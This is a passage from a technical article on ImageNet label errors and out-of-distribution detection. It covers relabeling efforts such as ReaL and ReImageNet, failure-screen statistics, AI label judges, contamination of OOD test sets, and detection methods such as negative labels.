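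Many of the images in that 20% again show both classes. Leaving them out reduces the error rates to about 28% for flagged images and 7% for unflagged ones. Weighting these rates by group size gives an overall error rate of about 9%, with only about a third of the errors in the flagged list. These estimates are rough because they rest on fewer than 2,000 images.

The comparison with experts also showed that workers choosing between two labels tended to accept the network's suggestion when the experts saw neither class in the image. For example, the workers accepted "scorpion" for a picture labelled "tick" that shows a camel spider, which is neither a tick nor a true scorpion. If the picture contains no object from the 1,000 classes, it is OOD, and relabelling it "scorpion" hides that. Even when workers answered "neither", the image may not be OOD, because they considered only two of the classes.

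### What training dynamics add

Confident learning uses only a network's final predictions. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead records the logits throughout training. Suppose a training image shows a bird but has the label "dog". Training on that image pushes the network towards "dog", but training on correctly labelled birds pushes it towards "bird", so the bird logit stays higher for much of training. The network is also slow to learn a correctly labelled dog of an uncommon breed, but training on other dogs helps, and the dog logit eventually becomes the highest.

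For each image, the method subtracts the highest other logit from the label's logit at every pass through the data, then averages the differences over training. A low average suggests a wrong label. To choose a cut-off, Pleiss and colleagues assign a small random sample of images to an invented extra class, so that their labels are all wrong, and look at their averages. They stop training early, before the network can memorise the wrong labels.

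When a large share of the images in standard datasets were given random wrong labels, the method found at least 90% of the mislabelled images, and at least 90% of the images it flagged were mislabelled. Results were worse when only a few labels were wrong, especially on CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet. Random errors, such as labelling a bird as a dog, are also easier to spot than mistakes people are likely to make, such as confusing two kinds of desert snake. The method works only on images in the training set, so checking ImageNet's validation set would require training on those images.

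### ReaL: judging classes proposed by models

Human relabelling avoids some of these problems, although models still influence it. *Are we done with ImageNet?* produced the ReaL labels using raters who compared several possible classes, which ImageNet's original workers did not do. For example, the raters changed one image's label from "passenger car" to "school bus".

To collect candidate labels for each image, the ReaL team first had five experts label 256 images. From 19 models, the team then chose six whose combined proposals covered 97% of the experts' labels. Each image had an average of 7.4 candidate labels, always including the original. If the models all agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review, which left 24,889 images to check.

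Five raters judged each remaining image against up to eight candidate labels at a time. For each label, they answered yes or no if they were 95% sure, and maybe otherwise. A statistical model then combined their answers and accounted for how often each rater seemed to be wrong. For images labelled as animals, it also counted the original label as a sixth rater's answer, because those labels draw indirectly on expert websites.

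The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images have no ReaL label because the raters' answers supported none of the candidates. These images aren't necessarily OOD, since they may show a known object that no model proposed. Some wrong labels may also go unnoticed because raters didn't check undisputed images. If the training labels contain a systematic mistake, the models may all learn it and agree with the same mistake in the validation set. According to the ReaL paper, its labels are also no better than the originals on closely related classes, which non-experts often can't tell apart.

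### ReImageNet: boxing every noticeable object

For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who drew a box around each noticeable object and gave it every ImageNet class that fitted. They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes so that an annotator could concentrate on a few similar ones at a time. Before labelling a group, the annotators studied its pictures and wrote a working definition of each class, because the class names can be misleading. For example, the pictures labelled "tiger cat" show tabby cats, oncillas and tigers.

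Software suggested five boxes per image and listed the 20 classes that an image-text model ranked most likely, with example pictures of each. The annotators could accept or ignore these suggestions. They could also mark an object as "not sure" or the whole image as containing no ImageNet class. They were told to prefer "not sure" if they had any doubt.

At first, annotators had to label every visible object. But some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. Volkov and colleagues then narrowed the task to objects that stand out at first sight.

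They also added a second pass, still under way when they published, in which annotators check finished images against the final definitions and new suggestions from multimodal language models. The idea came from an earlier project on 625 of the classes, which Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. Annotators in that project rechecked images where GPT-4o's answer differed from theirs. In about half of the disputed single-label cases, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own, so even careful relabelling had left many mistakes.

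ReImageNet sorts the 50,000 validation images as follows.

| ImageNet classes found | Original label | Images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One | Wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several | Right | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several | Wrong | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| None | Wrong | 1,886 | 3.8% |

In total, 6,036 labels, or about 12%, are wrong. For most of the 33.3% of images with several classes, the original label is right but incomplete. Nearly a third of the wrong labels (1,886 of 6,036) belong to images with no known class, so an image with a confirmed label error is much more likely to be OOD than a random image. However, later checks found known objects in some of the 1,886 images that the annotators had judged to contain none.

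Mislabelled images also tend to be hard to classify. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, correctly classified 97% of single-class images whose original label was right, but only 36% of those whose original label was wrong. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 81% and 46%. When a classifier disagrees with a wrong label, its own prediction is therefore often wrong too, and shouldn't simply replace the label.

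ReImageNet also has weaknesses. Its annotators are not wildlife experts, a mistaken class definition affects every picture of that class, and the suggestions may have influenced some of their decisions.

### Where the two relabelings disagree

Guo compared the two relabelings on the 48,912 images for which ReImageNet has a definite verdict. For 86% of these images, the two relabelings agree on whether the original label is right.

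| | ReaL: label right | ReaL: label wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReImageNet: label right | 39,054 | 4,448 |
| ReImageNet: label wrong | 2,402 | 3,008 |

The 86% figure overstates how well the two relabelings agree on which labels are wrong, because most labels are right and are usually marked right in both. If the wrong labels in each had been picked at random, the two would still have agreed on about 77% of images. Of the 9,858 labels marked wrong in at least one relabeling, only 31% are marked wrong in both.

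ReaL rejects more labels than ReImageNet, mainly because its raters accepted no candidate label for 6% of the images. An image's label is very likely wrong if both relabelings reject it. If only one does, the image needs another look.

### What failure screens collect

People who build difficult benchmarks often try to find hard images with a failure screen, which keeps only the images that one or more classifiers get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo ran such screens on the ImageNet validation set, where the relabelings show which labels are wrong. The figures below use ReImageNet's verdicts and leave out the 2% of images with an unsure annotation.

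The strictest screen keeps the 1,892 images that all 66 supervised classifiers get wrong. Of those with a definite verdict, 61% have a wrong label, or 69% according to the ReaL labels. Another 26% have a correct label but show several known objects, so the models may have named one of the others. Only 11% are the images a benchmark builder wants, with a correct label, a single object, and no model naming a class that is present. The remaining 2% or so presumably involve ImageNet's duplicate classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", where a model can identify the object and still miss the label.

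The share of wrong labels among the images a screen keeps follows from three other quantities:

θ = πc/f

Here θ is the share of wrong labels among the images that the screen keeps, π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, c is the fraction of mislabelled images that the screen keeps, and f is the fraction of all images that it keeps. In a set of N images, πN have wrong labels and the screen keeps πcN of them. It keeps fN images in total, so θ = πcN/(fN) = πc/f.

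For the strictest screen, θ is 0.61, π is 0.111 and f is 0.038. Rearranging the formula gives

c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

so the screen catches only about 21% of all label errors. At least one of the 66 models agrees with the wrong label on each of the other 79%. The same calculation for milder screens shows how this trade-off works.

| Images kept | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label | Share of all label errors caught |
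| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-50 is wrong | 23.5% | 28% | 59% |
| At least 40 of 66 models are wrong | 14.6% | 38% | 50% |
| At least 50 of 66 models are wrong | 11.5% | 42% | 43% |
| All 66 models are wrong | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

A strict screen gives a short list made up mostly of label errors, while a mild one finds more of the errors but also raises many false alarms. The choice of classifier also matters, since wrong labels account for 18% of the apparent mistakes made by AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

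Guo found that the share of wrong labels roughly follows one curve, rising by a factor of about 1.34 each time extra models halve the number of images kept. Reducing the images kept from 23.5% to 3.8% takes about 2.6 halvings, which would raise the share of wrong labels from 28% to about 60%, close to the measured 61%. The curve also predicted the results for screens built from 36 models of other kinds to within 2.4 percentage points on average.

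The curve works less well on new images. ImageNet-V2 is a set of 10,000 photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's. The curve predicted that 46% of the ImageNet-V2 images that all 66 models got wrong would be mislabelled, but human relabelling found that 67% were. Anyone using the curve on a new collection of images should therefore check a sample by hand first.

Giving the classifier more attempts doesn't reliably separate hard images from mislabelled ones. Guo tested a ResNet-50 on 324 zoomed crops of each image it had misclassified. At least one crop produced the original label for 90% of the correctly labelled images, but also for 78% of the mislabelled ones. A crop of a mislabelled image may show something that resembles the labelled class, so a match after zooming in is weak evidence that the label is correct.

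Strict screens behave much like detectors of label errors. Guo ranked the images by the average probability that the 66 models gave to the label, then selected the lowest-ranked images, matching the number that the strictest screen keeps. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, compared with 61% of the images kept by the screen, and the two sets shared 77% of their images.

Some hard images have correct labels. Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 models get wrong, 444 show only the labelled class, according to both relabelings. The 36 models not used in the screen averaged 44% accuracy on these 444 images, compared with 79% on the whole validation set.

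### Why ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A differ

Two published benchmarks that were built by first selecting images that models misclassified have very different rates of label error. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and about half of them come from ImageNet. Guo matched 5,646 of the ImageNet images to their originals in the validation set. Of the 5,464 with a definite verdict, 32% contain none of the classes that the benchmark accepts as answers, almost three times the 11.1% in ImageNet as a whole.

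Correcting those labels hardly makes the benchmark easier. When Guo accepted only the classes actually present, the best model's accuracy on images that contain a known class rose from 64.3% to just 65.3%. The correction made 26% of the model's former errors count as right, but it also made 13% of its former successes count as wrong, because they had matched a wrong label.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 web photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes. Annotators selected clear pictures of single objects from images that a ResNet-50 got wrong in ten crops. Nobody has relabelled the whole set, so Guo had a volunteer judge 200 of the images without seeing any model's answer. The volunteer could decide on 140, and 10% of those had a wrong label, about the same rate as in ImageNet. The sample is small, and its full error rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37% depending on the 60 undecided images, but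 there is no sign that selecting images the ResNet-50 got wrong raised the share of wrong labels.

Guo attributes much of the difference to the restricted list of answers. Suppose a network mistakes a school bus for a minibus. If "minibus" is not among the 200 allowed classes, the network may correctly choose "school bus" instead, so the screen drops the image. The restriction removes many images this way, but seems to remove correctly labelled and mislabelled ones at about the same rate.

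To test this, Guo ran ImageNet-A's rule on the validation images of the same 200 classes, where 6.5% of labels are wrong. With all 1,000 classes allowed as answers, the rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. With only the 200 classes allowed, it kept 2.3%, and 24% of those had wrong labels. The restricted version kept a third as many images but was no better at picking out label errors. On the general curve, about 60% of the images would have wrong labels when a rule keeps so few.

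The restricted list can't be the whole explanation, since 24% is still almost four times the starting rate of 6.5%. Guo's rerun left out the last stage of building ImageNet-A, in which annotators chose clear pictures of single objects. That stage probably removed many of the remaining errors.

### AI judges

Guo also tested whether two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, could check the labels. Each model received an image, the benchmark's label and up to four alternatives proposed by classifiers, with a definition of every class, and decided whether the benchmark's label was correct. An image counted as mislabelled only if both models rejected the label.

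The judges checked the labels of 486 validation images from strict failure screens. With ReImageNet as the reference, 86% of the labels they rejected were wrong (precision 0.86), and they caught 68% of the wrong labels (recall 0.68). On the same images, ReaL had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.81, so the judges raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

| Images | Share with a wrong label | Judges' precision | Judges' recall |
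| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From strict failure screens | 50% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Random validation images | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A, against the volunteer's verdicts | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Precision was lower on random images even though the judges rejected a smaller share of the correct labels there, about 3% compared with about 11% in the screened set. Correct labels are so common among random images that false alarms, even at this low rate, make up a large share of the rejections.

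The judges' low recall is the more serious problem. On ImageNet-A, they caught only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found. The volunteer missed four of 14 wrong labels in a set of test images with known answers. When both judges reject a label in a batch full of suspected errors, the label is probably wrong, but their approval is much weaker evidence that a label is right.

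## Confirming that an image shows none of the known classes

To confirm that an image is OOD, someone has to check that none of the 1,000 classes appears anywhere in it, including the background. A low outlier score or a wrong label isn't enough. A woollen cucumber may get a low score and the sidewinder has the wrong label, but both belong to known classes.

The easiest way to confirm that an image shows none of the known classes is usually to identify what it does show. Once an annotator has identified a fish as a Denison barb, they can look up whether any ImageNet class includes Denison barbs, then check the rest of the image for objects from known classes. An annotator who knows only that the fish isn't an electric ray still has to rule out every other fish class in ImageNet.

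Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) took most of the 64 classes in NINCO, their test set of unfamiliar images, from iNaturalist, where experts had already identified the species. They then checked every image for objects from the 1,000 known classes, with a classifier's five most probable classes displayed next to it as a reminder. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible, or if they couldn't tell. An image flagged in the ImageNet validation set comes only with a label that may be wrong, so annotators must first identify what it shows.

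### Five kinds of evidence

Rozumnyi and colleagues checked whether any of the known classes appeared in 2,597 validation images that the ReImageNet annotators had not assigned to any class. They gave their own annotators five kinds of evidence about each image.

| Evidence | Use |
| --- | --- |
| A description by GPT-5.4 | Suggests a known class or, if none fits, the most specific other name |
| Reverse image search | Finds the source of the photograph, or a likely species or model |
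| The original ImageNet label | Shows which class somebody once took the image for |
| The known classes that a vision-language model ranks closest to the image | Allows a visual comparison with each of them |
| The known classes that people often confuse with the original label | Adds likely alternatives that the model may have ranked low |

The vision-language model, which matches pictures with text, can find a known class that looks like the object even if the two are unrelated. The list of common confusions comes from corrections that the ReImageNet annotators made to other images with the same original label. The annotators had to compare the Denison barb with the classes from both sources before accepting it as OOD.

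GPT-5.4 was told to name only the most prominent object, so its description is little help in finding objects from known classes in the background. The annotators had to look for those themselves.

Two annotators who knew the full list of classes independently labeled each image OOD, ID or ambiguous. If they chose OOD, they also had to name what the image showed. The label was final if both annotators agreed. Otherwise, a third annotator joined them to review the image, and it counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

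This procedure protects well against one annotator overlooking something, but less well against misleading evidence. Both annotators saw the same suggestion from GPT-5.4, so a convincing wrong name could persuade both of them, and the joint review did not cover images on which they agreed.

### What the 2,597 candidates showed

The ReImageNet annotators had marked 474 of the candidates as containing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain.

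| ReImageNet's mark | Candidates | OOD | Known class present | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 (43.2%) | 197 (41.6%) | 72 (15.2%) |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 (21.2%) | 765 (36.0%) | 908 (42.8%) |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 (25.2%) | 962 (37.0%) | 980 (37.7%) |

More of these images showed a known class than an unknown one, even though trained annotators had already failed to place them in any class. The result for the 474 is more surprising, because the annotators were supposed to choose "not sure" if they had any doubt.

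The annotators mistook only 197 of the more than 48,000 validation images that show a known class for OOD images, an error rate of about 0.4%. But OOD images are so rare in ImageNet that these mistakes were almost as numerous as the 205 confirmed OOD images. Anyone who searches a large, mostly ordinary collection for OOD images will face the same difficulty, so a second check of the images they find is worth the effort.

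The 655 confirmed images show 522 different things, and 58% of the images are labelled as an animal class. In 358 of the 655, the object is closely related to the labelled class, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". These images are hard to confirm without a specific name for the object, because "some kind of small wild cat" would not rule out a lynx.

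Requiring a name also makes the confirmed set incomplete. Any unknown object that nobody could identify ended up among the 980 ambiguous images, along with known objects too unclear to recognise.

### Why the counts differ from ReImageNet's

Volkov and colleagues report 1,886 validation images with no known class, a count that matches neither the 474 nor the 2,597. Neither paper explains the difference.

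If annotators marked only 474 images as containing no ImageNet class, most of the 1,886 must be images they were unsure about. The annotation software let them attach possible classes to an object they couldn't identify, and the two papers may have counted such images differently. The papers may also have used different versions of the annotations, which Volkov and colleagues were still revising. Removing the 962 images in which Rozumnyi and colleagues found a known class would leave 1,635, so that correction doesn't explain the figure.

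The 1,886 images are therefore best treated as candidates. The 655 confirmed as OOD make up 1.3% of the validation set, and adding every ambiguous image would bring the share to 3.3%. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not recheck the images that ReImageNet assigned to a class, so there may be more OOD images among them.

The difference matters when judging detectors because the 1,886 images could account for about 17% of the errors of a 78%-accurate classifier, but the 655 confirmed ones for only 6%.

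### Where a class ends

People can agree on what an image shows and still disagree about whether it is out-of-distribution. ImageNet's orangutan class is named "orangutan, orang, orangutang, *Pongo pygmaeus*". *Pongo pygmaeus* is the scientific name of the Bornean orangutan only, so a Sumatran orangutan fits the first three names but not the last.

Bitterwolf and colleagues count an object as OOD only if it fits none of the names of any class. They count the Sumatran orangutan as ID because it fits the name "orangutan", and ImageNet's makers searched for pictures under every name, so the class could include Sumatran orangutans. They count the northern elephant seal as OOD, although it resembles a sea lion, because the two differ in several ways. For example, only sea lions have external ears.

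Volkov and colleagues instead base their definitions on the pictures in each class. According to WordNet, the class "ear, spike, capitulum" covers the spikes of any grain, but nearly all its pictures show corn. An annotator who follows the class name could therefore label an ear of wheat ID, while one who follows the pictures could label it OOD.

Violas and violins are clearly defined, but most photographs don't show the difference in size that separates them. A scale reference or the source of the photograph might help identify the instrument. If nothing does, the verdict should be "ambiguous".

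Yang and colleagues give another example from an earlier test set that included "basin" as an unfamiliar class. Many of the "basin" pictures look just like those in ImageNet's "lakeside" class, and either label would be correct. A picture that fits "lakeside" is in-distribution even if "basin" describes it equally well.

The makers of a test set can leave such cases out, but someone sorting a batch of flagged images has to assign them to a category. That person should write down the rule they used so that others can apply it to similar images.

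### Measuring the degree of shift

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the problem to the puzzle of the heap. If you remove grains of sand one at a time, no single grain marks the point where the heap stops being a heap. They argue that, similarly, no precise amount of difference makes an image OOD, so researchers should measure how different it is instead of labeling it OOD or not.

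To measure it, they multiply CLIP's features by a matrix that rearranges them into two halves, one for content and one for style. They train the matrix on text, because a phrase's content and style are easy to change separately. For example, "a photo of a weasel" shares only its content with "a sketch of a weasel" and only its style with "a photo of a tuba". Training pushes together the content halves of the two weasel phrases and the style halves of the two photo phrases. CLIP gives matching texts and pictures similar features, so the same matrix can also split a picture's features.

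The content shift of an image x is its distance to the closest ImageNet image i, using only the content half:

D(x) = minᵢ dist(x_content, i_content)

The style shift uses the other half in the same way. Long and colleagues divided each measure into eight levels, which sorted the pictures in ImageNet-21K into 64 groups. The lowest content levels contain close relatives of known classes, such as animal subspecies, and the highest contain plainly different things, such as gaskets.

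They then tested detectors on a ResNet-50. For most methods, AUROC rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the lowest content level to the highest. MSP gained an average of 5.6 points per level. A single average over a test set therefore hides a large difference in AUROC between close relatives and distant objects.

Style had a much smaller effect on these pictures, whereas Yang and colleagues found that detectors respond strongly to sketches and other renditions. Long and colleagues suggest that the styles in ImageNet-21K are too similar to ImageNet's to have much effect. When they generated images in more extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, many detectors became more likely to flag them as the style shift grew.

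Grading helps report how hard a set of OOD images is, but it doesn't replace the decision about a single image. Someone adding classes to a classifier still has to decide whether the tayra needs its own class. The grade also depends on what CLIP has learned. If CLIP gives tayras and weasels nearly the same features, the tayra will have a small content shift, even if a zoologist can easily tell the two apart.

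A grade also wouldn't settle most ambiguous cases in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Those annotators lacked enough evidence to identify the object, which is a different problem from knowing that an animal is a Sumatran orangutan but not whether to count it as one of the known classes.

### Giving a model other names to choose from

Annotators can recognise an OOD image because, unlike an ordinary ImageNet classifier, they can name something outside the 1,000 classes. For example, ImageNet has a class for sea lions but none for fur seals, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a vision transformer with a Mahalanobis detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seal pictures as ID. A transformer trained to recognise the classes of ImageNet-21K, which include "fur seal", chose that name for 92% of the pictures and "sea lion" for 6%.

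Vision-language models such as CLIP can use new class names without retraining. They turn an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is higher when the text fits the image. To classify an image, they compare it with the name of every known class and pick the best match.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add a list of "negative labels", names of things outside the known classes. Their method, NegLabel, scores an image by how much of its total similarity goes to the known names:

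s(x) = Σ_c exp(cos(x, t_c)/τ) / [Σ_c exp(cos(x, t_c)/τ) + Σ_m exp(cos(x, n_m)/τ)]

Here t_c is the text for known class c, n_m is the text for negative label m, and τ is a constant, usually 0.01, that magnifies small differences in similarity. The detector flags images with a low score.

Suppose a picture of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel" and 0.33 to "tayra". If "tayra" is on the list and the other labels' similarities are low enough to ignore, the score is exp(30)/(exp(30) + exp(33)), or about 0.05, and the detector flags the picture. A picture of a weasel with the two similarities reversed gets 0.95.

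If the list instead contains 5,000 unrelated words, each with a similarity of 0.10, they add only 5,000 × exp(10) to the denominator. This is negligible compared with exp(30), so the tayra scores almost exactly 1 and is mistaken for a familiar image.

Unlike MSP, the score doesn't fall just because a picture shows several known objects. If "keyboard" and "computer mouse" both fit a picture, both count towards the known share, so the score stays close to 1 unless a negative label also fits. Jiang and colleagues note that confusing similar classes, such as husky and malamute, doesn't lower the score either.

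### Which names help

Jiang and colleagues took their negative labels from the nouns and adjectives in WordNet and kept the 10,000 least similar to the known class names. A word too close to a known class would match many ordinary pictures and cause false alarms. With these labels, CLIP had an average FPR@95 of 25.4% on an older set of ImageNet benchmarks.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several lists of names on their 655 confirmed OOD images, using eight vision-language models. For the version without alternatives, they used the best of seven ordinary scores for each model. One AI-generated list came from EOE, a method that prompts a language model for categories missing from the known classes and adds a small penalty to the score. For another, they asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that people could easily confuse with each known class. An example for "German shepherd" might be "Dutch shepherd".

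| Alternative names | Number of names | Mean FPR@95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet terms unlike the known classes | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Missing categories suggested by AI (EOE) | 500 | 70.2% |
| AI-generated close relatives of each class | About 19,600 | 58.6% |
| Close relatives and WordNet terms together | About 24,600 | 58.8% |
| True names of the 655 images | 522 | 13.8% |

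The close relatives beat both the WordNet terms and EOE on all eight models. This fits the tayra example, because a list chosen to be unlike the known classes would probably leave out the animal that somebody mistook for a weasel. *NegAS* (2026), a method for detecting unfamiliar objects within larger scenes, also gets names from a language model but then keeps those least similar to the known classes, which would probably discard many of the names needed for Fi-ImageNet-1k.

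The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the source of the names. EOE's FPR@95 was 70.2% when its prompt asked for kinds of objects missing from the list. When the prompt asked for similar-looking things from unrelated domains, it was 83.4%, worse than with no alternatives. EOE's results also varied more between generated lists, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 points for the lists of close relatives.

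The close relatives may have had a small advantage in this test. GPT-5.4 generated them, and it had also suggested names to the annotators who decided which images to include. Images that GPT-5.4 could name may therefore have been more likely to get into the test set.

On less similar images, the ranking of the lists changes.

| Unfamiliar images | WordNet terms | Close relatives | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
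| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |
| Mean of 13 sets other than Fi-ImageNet-1k | 47.2% | 58.3% | 46.8% |

WordNet terms work very well for the plant images, most of which don't resemble any ImageNet class, and the close relatives do much worse on the plants. The combined list is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect. It was best on eight of the 13 other sets and nearly as good as the close relatives on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

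Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the 13.8% that the models can already tell most of these images from known classes, and that the main obstacle is finding the right names. The evidence supports this, but a practical list is unlikely to get as low as 13.8%. The list of true names contains only the 522 needed for the test. Someone who doesn't know the answers would need a far longer list to cover them all, and the extra names would also match some ordinary pictures. This would raise the risk of false alarms on known images, so the threshold would have to be lower and more OOD images would pass.

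Their results show some sign of this. Increasing the number of relatives per class from 20 to an average of about 74 raised FPR@95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k from about 59% to 60.9%. On NINCO, however, longer lists kept helping, and FPR@95 fell from 49.9% with five names per class to 40.6% with 60.

Even the best practical combination of model and list accepted 51% of the confirmed OOD images, so a high score is poor evidence that an image is ID. The method is more useful for giving annotators a name to look up, such as "tayra" if it matches a flagged image better than any known class does.

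### Training on examples of unfamiliar images

Another option is to train the classifier on unfamiliar images too. One way is to add a "none of these" class, so that a classifier with K known classes has K + 1 possible answers. Softmax can then assign some probability to "none of these".

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a small scale with pictures from CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and then showed it the other classes. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups. It did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, because they resemble porcupines more than cups or skyscrapers.

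Outlier exposure keeps the original K classes and instead trains the network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images. Its loss is

L = E_known[−log p_y(x)] + α E_outlier[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

The first term is the usual loss for a known image x with label y. The second term applies to an outlier x′ and is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, which is 0.001 for 1,000 classes. The constant α sets how much weight the outliers get.

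Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure. The exposed network was better at detecting most of the new-class test sets but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers it had trained on. It was also less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy on images with covariate shift (known objects in unfamiliar styles) fell by more than 10%, apparently because it had been trained to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures.

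Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability over many classes when an image shows an unfamiliar object. A photograph of a crowded desk can produce a similar spread because it shows several known objects. Outlier exposure may therefore help the network flag more OOD images without making them easier to tell from photographs like this one.

These experiments used small networks and few classes, and the keyboard-and-porcupine classifier was trained on only two kinds of outlier. An ImageNet classifier trained on thousands of varied outliers might do considerably better. But the results agree with those for negative labels, where plant names helped detect plants and the names of close relatives helped detect close relatives. A classifier with an extra class would probably have to be trained on pictures of tayras or similar animals to detect a tayra, whereas someone using negative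 labels can add the word "tayra" to the list without retraining.

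## How errors in the test sets distorted the comparison of detectors

Confirming that an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) takes so much work that researchers built many test sets by relying on class names instead. If a class in a source dataset seemed to be missing from ImageNet-1k, they treated its images as OOD. These sets were then used to rank detectors, so any objects from ImageNet-1k classes in the images affected which methods looked best.

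### Known objects in "unfamiliar" images

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the most common test sets and looked for objects from the 1,000 known classes. They left unclear images out of the count.

| Test set | What it contains | Images with a known object |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | Classes far from the known ones in WordNet | 53.4% |
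| SSB-hard | Classes close to the known ones in WordNet | 41.6% |
| COOD | Other ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | Randomly chosen ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an earlier ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
| Textures | Surface patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Hand-checked photographs | 4.9% |
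| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

One of the two ways known objects get into a test set is categorical contamination, where a whole class overlaps with a known one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", but "hay" is an ImageNet class, and most of the fungi in Species count as "mushroom". Comparing the two lists of classes catches many of these cases but misses others, such as ImageNet-21K's "police dog". That class is neither above nor below any dog breed in WordNet, but most of its pictures show German shepherds.

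Incidental contamination occurs when an image from a new class also shows an object from a known class. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and many images in the "striped" class of Textures show zebras. Researchers can find this only by looking at the images. Others had removed four overlapping classes from Textures, such as "honeycombed", but 20.0% of the remaining images still contained a known object.

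### How a correct decision becomes an error

One test image shows a flying fox, a bat that belongs to no ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. "Orange" is an ImageNet class, so the image is in-distribution and a detector should accept it. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared two networks on this image, both with a threshold at a maximum softmax probability of 38%.

A vision transformer recognised the oranges with a confidence above 38%, so its detector accepted the image. Because the test set labels every image OOD, this correct decision counted as a false positive. A weaker ResNet-50 misclassified the image as a squirrel monkey with a confidence below 38%, so its detector flagged the image, which counted as a success.

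The effect on a whole test set follows from a short formula:

reported FPR = p × k + (1 − p) × u

A good detector accepts most images that contain a known object and rejects most that are genuinely unfamiliar. But when the test set includes images of known objects, accepting them raises the reported error. In Species, 57% of the test images contain a known object, so a detector that accepted 95% of those and rejected every genuinely unfamiliar image would have a reported false positive rate (FPR) of 54%.

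The formula can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a test set has 57 images with known objects and 43 without. A weak detector accepts 34 of the 57 and 13 of the 43, and a strong one accepts 51 and 6. The reported FPR counts every accepted image, so it is 47% for the weak detector and 57% for the strong one, although the weak detector accepts 30% of the images without known objects and the strong one only 14%.

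Contamination can hide differences between detectors even when it doesn't change their ranking. With an EfficientNetV2 trained only on ImageNet-1k, FPR@95 on the Species sample was 72.0% for MSP and 68.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. After Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images with known objects, the rates were 52.9% and 41.9%, so the gap grew from 4 points to 11. The gap had been smaller before because both scores accepted nearly the same share of the removed images (86% and 88% by the formula).

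Cleaning the test sets also lowered the false positive rate of a pretrained vision transformer. On Species, the rate fell by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. With one strong detector, more than 85% of the "false positives" on Species contained a known object.

### NINCO and its hardest classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO test set to avoid these errors. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, of which 37 are living things and the rest are foods, scenes and objects such as fireworks and gramophones. Because the classes range from 31 to 176 images, the team computes FPR@95 for each class and averages the results, which gives every class equal weight.

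Their best detector, the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, had an average FPR of 27.5%, but the rate varied widely between classes. The detector accepted no sweet peas and 3% of silver-haired bats, but 91% of cat-faced spiders, which the network classified as barn spiders. A person might well make the same mistake. The detector also accepted 84% of doughnuts (as bagels), which most people can tell apart, along with 73% of chicken quesadillas (as burritos) and 69% of the plates of spaghetti bolognese (as carbonara).

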